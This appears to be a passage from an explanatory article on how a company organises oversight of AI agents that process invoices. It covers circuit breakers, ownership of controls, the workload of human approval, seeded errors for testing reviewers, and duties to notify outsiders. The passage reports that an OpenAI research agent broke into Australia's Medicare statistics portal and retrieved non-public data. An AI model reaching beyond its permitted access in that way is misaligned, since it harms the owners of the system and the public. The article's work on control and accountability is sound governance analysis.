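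Software can also stop an agent. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* describes guidance from specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, that recommends circuit breakers, which suspend an agent when it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm. Somebody still has to choose the threshold and decide when the agent may start again. If the operations manager sets the threshold and the finance director approves restarts, the person under pressure to get invoices paid can't quietly loosen the threshold.

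### What official guidance leaves to the company

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership for agent systems in their policies, and to assign responsibility for errors clearly. They also say that designers or operators, never the agent itself, should decide when an action needs human approval. Their advice is for developers, vendors and operators. The invoice company is both developer and operator, so it still has to divide the work among its own departments.

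Reid and colleagues are more specific, suggesting that every agent have a named owner and that accountability for harmful outcomes be assigned in advance to roles such as system owner, approval authority or control owner. Accountability then doesn't depend on finding a single culprit afterwards. Some failures have no culprit, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable.

After the false notice about bank details, for example, the teams behind the mail agent and the records agent could argue for weeks about whose agent was at fault. If the finance director is already responsible for permissions, she has to explain why a change of bank details didn't need approval, whatever the teams conclude.

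IMDA illustrates how an organisation might divide the work among four groups:

- Senior decision makers set the permitted uses and the limits on data.
- Product teams build, test and monitor the agents.
- Cybersecurity teams set the basic protections, test them and respond to incidents.
- Users follow the policies and report problems.

Under this division, a product team that monitors the agent would receive an alert first, then pass it to a cybersecurity team that handles incidents. Alerts have their own row in the table because the company has to decide who judges whether an odd payment counts as an incident, particularly when the product team is off duty.

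IMDA also recommends tying each agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. The invoice company should require a person, so that the on-call staff have someone to telephone.

In another of the framework's case studies, the accounting and consulting firm PwC Singapore describes three agents that draft sections of internal reports. The manager who owns the use case is accountable for whether it is appropriate and whether people supervise it properly. A technology risk team advises on controls, a development team called the AI Factory builds and monitors the system, and users check every draft. Because the AI Factory builds the whole application, it owns the handoffs between agents without needing a special rule. The invoice system needs the rule because three teams develop it. PwC's example is a better guide to naming owners than to choosing controls, since a bad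 payment is harder to correct than a bad draft.

### Three ways to organise the work

Published experience offers limited help in deciding where to place security specialists in an organisation. The companies in IMDA's case studies describe their own systems, and Reid and colleagues based their account of industry practice on conversations with practitioners. Neither document compares ways of dividing security work between teams. Help Net Security cites McKinsey figures showing that 80 per cent of organisations have adopted AI and 10 per cent have AI governance. This suggests that many have not assigned the work at all, but it doesn't show how the others do it. The most practical way to choose between arrangements is to compare how each would fail.

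If a central security team reviews every agent, the same people can follow an attack path from one department to another, and no product manager can hurry them. But changes have to wait for review. If 15 teams each change an agent once a week and each review takes one reviewer a day, two reviewers can handle ten changes a week and fall behind by five. Teams may then hold back small improvements or stop reporting changes.

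The pharmaceutical company MSD shortens the queue by sorting agents into five levels of agency, according to its case study for IMDA. Lower-level agents go through a light process, and higher-level agents need a review by specialists in the company's overall systems. This method can miss risks in multi-agent systems. The mail agent might qualify for the light process because it can only read e-mail and pass on four fields, even though most of the attack paths in the invoice system begin there. The company should sort changes by the most harmful action at the end of the attack path rather than by what the agent can do alone.

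A specialist inside each product team hears about changes before anybody has written the code and knows what a normal credit note looks like. But three specialists who each protect one team's agents could recreate the gap between the mail agent and the coordinator. They also report to managers with deadlines, and there may not be enough of them for every team. This arrangement needs somebody to bring the specialists together whenever one team's change affects another team.

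The third arrangement is a shared platform that enforces safe defaults. Each new agent automatically gets its own identity and full logging, and it cannot use any tool until somebody grants access. At the event that MeriTalk covered, Judson Walker of the network security company Versa Networks argued for controlling policy centrally and enforcing it close to the protected systems. IMDA similarly recommends issuing and tracking all agent identities centrally, which would help a company find agents that nobody uses any more.

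A platform protects teams that know little about security, but a bad default setting affects all of them at once. The platform also can't determine whether half a delivery justifies half the price. Some agents, especially those built into purchased software, may bypass the platform completely. MSD confines such agents to their vendor's own product by default, and it is adding policy enforcement at its gateway before it allows more autonomy.

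The invoice company would probably do best with a platform for the rules that apply to every agent and one member of the security team responsible for the paths that end in payments or changes of bank details. It doesn't need a separate AI security department. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, partly because agents run on ordinary software and networks. Specialists in product teams would become worthwhile if the company had too many agents for one person to keep up with the changes.

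### How many approvals people can handle

Human approval is a job that takes time, and companies often add it to a design without working out how much. If the agents make 400 requests a day and each takes 3 minutes to check, the work takes 20 hours:

400 × 3 minutes = 1,200 minutes = 20 hours

Checking every request would occupy two and a half people full time. If the policy engine sends only one request in ten to a person, the work takes 2 hours. This is safe only if the engine selects requests by risk. If it selected them at random, a false invoice would have a 90 per cent chance of going through without a person checking it.

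Some requests take longer to review. IMDA suggests that reviewers of high-risk actions could be required to give a written reason for their decision. If this means that five of the 40 daily requests take ten minutes each instead of three, the total review time rises from 120 to 155 minutes (35 × 3 + 5 × 10). The extra 35 minutes are probably worthwhile for large payments, but the company has to include them in someone's work schedule.

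The company also needs to decide what happens when a reviewer has more requests than she has time for. If 60 requests arrive and she has two hours, she can leave 20 until tomorrow or spend two minutes on each instead of three. People who feel responsible for a queue will often rush. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer at each level of risk, and slowing the system down, pausing less important agents or adding reviewers when the load exceeds it. The platform can enforce the maximum by holding back the extra requests. Otherwise, an attacker could send many odd invoices to make the reviewer hurry.

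IMDA advises denying an action by default if nobody is available to approve it. A payment could then wait over a weekend, so the finance director should know which suppliers would charge for the delay and arrange for someone to be available to approve their payments.

Reducing the number of approval requests helps more than asking reviewers to work faster. Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy lets engineers approve a command once for a whole project, but requests approval again if a later command of the same type looks suspicious. Similarly, the invoice company's finance director could approve the monthly rent once, and the engine would request approval again only if the amount, account or date changed.

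### Checking the reviewers

Reviewers can become less careful without anybody noticing. Reid and colleagues describe how people come to trust an automated system that is usually right, and how repeated requests wear down their attention until they approve by reflex. Reviewers may eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work. Keeping some decisions entirely for people can slow that loss. For example, the finance department could process one day's invoices each month without the agents.

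IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. Both measures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If a reviewer rejects one request in 500, she may be approving requests without reading them, or the agents may be making very few mistakes.

The security team can use seeded errors to tell these explanations apart. It puts a request that it knows to be wrong into the normal queue, such as an invoice from a real supplier with two digits of the account number swapped. The platform blocks the payment even if the reviewer approves it. The team can then count how many of these errors the reviewers catch.

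Suppose the team plants 20 errors in a month and the reviewers catch 16, or 80 per cent. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 56 to 94 per cent. After six months at the same rate, with 96 caught out of 120, the interval narrows to roughly 72 to 87 per cent. The company should therefore wait for several months of results before concluding that reviewers have become better or worse.

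Reid and colleagues also suggest replaying real past cases. The right decision in these may be unclear, so people with plenty of time settle it first. The team then checks how often reviewers reach the same decision under their normal workload. If reviewers often reach a different decision, that suggests the workload is the problem and more training would not help much.

The results probably overstate how well the reviewers would catch real fraud. Real fraud is likely to be far rarer than 20 planted errors in 800 requests, and people look harder for something they expect to find. Seeded errors also test only the kinds of fraud that somebody at the company has thought of. Reviewers should know that some requests are planted, but not which ones.

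### Whether a person must always be involved

Two US officials disagreed about human involvement in October 2026, at a conference in Washington that MeriTalk covered. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that a human "has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, because of cutbacks and limited support from contractors. He preferred to let the tools do the work and report back to employees, while restricting the tools' privileges and monitoring them continuously.

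Neither official gave figures, but Rojas's position is more convincing where there are hundreds of small steps, because requiring somebody to check all 400 requests would produce either a backlog or careless approvals. Phogat's is more convincing for actions that nobody can reverse. A report the next day doesn't recover a payment, and a person can refuse a payment that breaks no rule but makes no sense, such as a third order of the same machine in a week.

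Rojas's alternative also needs more staff than it seems to. Somebody has to read the reports and answer the alerts, and the example filter in the monitoring plan produced more than seven hours of false alarms a day. An agency without enough staff for approvals may not have enough for monitoring either. Removing some of the agent's permissions often takes the least staff time, because it creates no daily work. Rojas would presumably agree, since he said he wouldn't want to give an agent his own privileges.

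### The Medicare portal and the duty to tell others

A company also needs somebody to tell outsiders when its agents have harmed them. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses e-mails and text messages presented to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The table gives Australian dates. The break-in took place early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, and many reports give the earlier date.

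| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the e-mail, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
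| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability and report it to the national cyber security centre | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

The harm seems to have been small. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said its agents had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence they had accessed patient records. But the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, and anyone else who found it could have used it until Services Australia fixed the fault.

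The first 54 days are partly excusable, because OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of past runs. The next 29 days are harder to justify, because OpenAI's security team had already written the incident down, and an early warning would have needed little more than the portal's address and a description of the fault. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice. OpenAI had used a public address for reporting security weaknesses, which Services Australia's staff checked once a day.

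The agency's handling of the report also had flaws. Its staff had no faster route for a message about a break-in that had already happened, and a weekend passed before they began to verify the report. The government had not noticed the intrusion either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the official investigation will examine why. The government has also signalled national standards that could require AI companies to report such incidents.

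The invoice company could cause an incident like this or be affected by one. If its report agent sends one supplier's prices to another, the finance director has to tell the supplier whose prices were sent. If personal data leaks, European law generally gives the company 72 hours after it becomes aware of the breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anybody at risk. The company should therefore count the 72 hours from when the security team has good reason to believe that an outsider is affected, without waiting for the full explanation. It can send what it knows and correct the details later.

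The contact list should include the bank's fraud desk, the auditors and a security contact at each large supplier, with telephone numbers as well as e-mail addresses. The company should also publish a security e-mail address and have the on-call staff check it at weekends. If another company's agent has changed an account number in the supplier database, the warning may arrive there, possibly only hours before the next payment run.

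### Questions that expose a missing owner

The responsibility table can look complete and still be wrong, because people change jobs and teams remember agreements differently. Infosecurity Magazine suggests starting with one agent and one important action it took last week, then using only existing records to establish the agent's identity, its permissions and why the system allowed the action. The reviewers could choose a payment and ask the people involved the questions below. They should ask two people each question separately. If the answers differ, or if somebody names a whole department, probably nobody is responsible for the job.

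1. Who has to agree before the IT department adds a field to the mail agent's messages?
2. Who can refuse the finance director's request for a higher payment limit?
3. Who would notice if the records agent stopped writing to the log?
4. Who decides whether a vendor's model update is large enough to need new tests?
5. Who takes over an agent when its owner leaves the company?
6. Who approves urgent payments when the usual reviewer is ill?
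7. Who reads the security mailbox on a Sunday?
8. Who telephones a supplier whose bank details an attacker has changed?
9. Who can revoke the payments agent's credentials at three in the morning, and when did that person last practise doing it?
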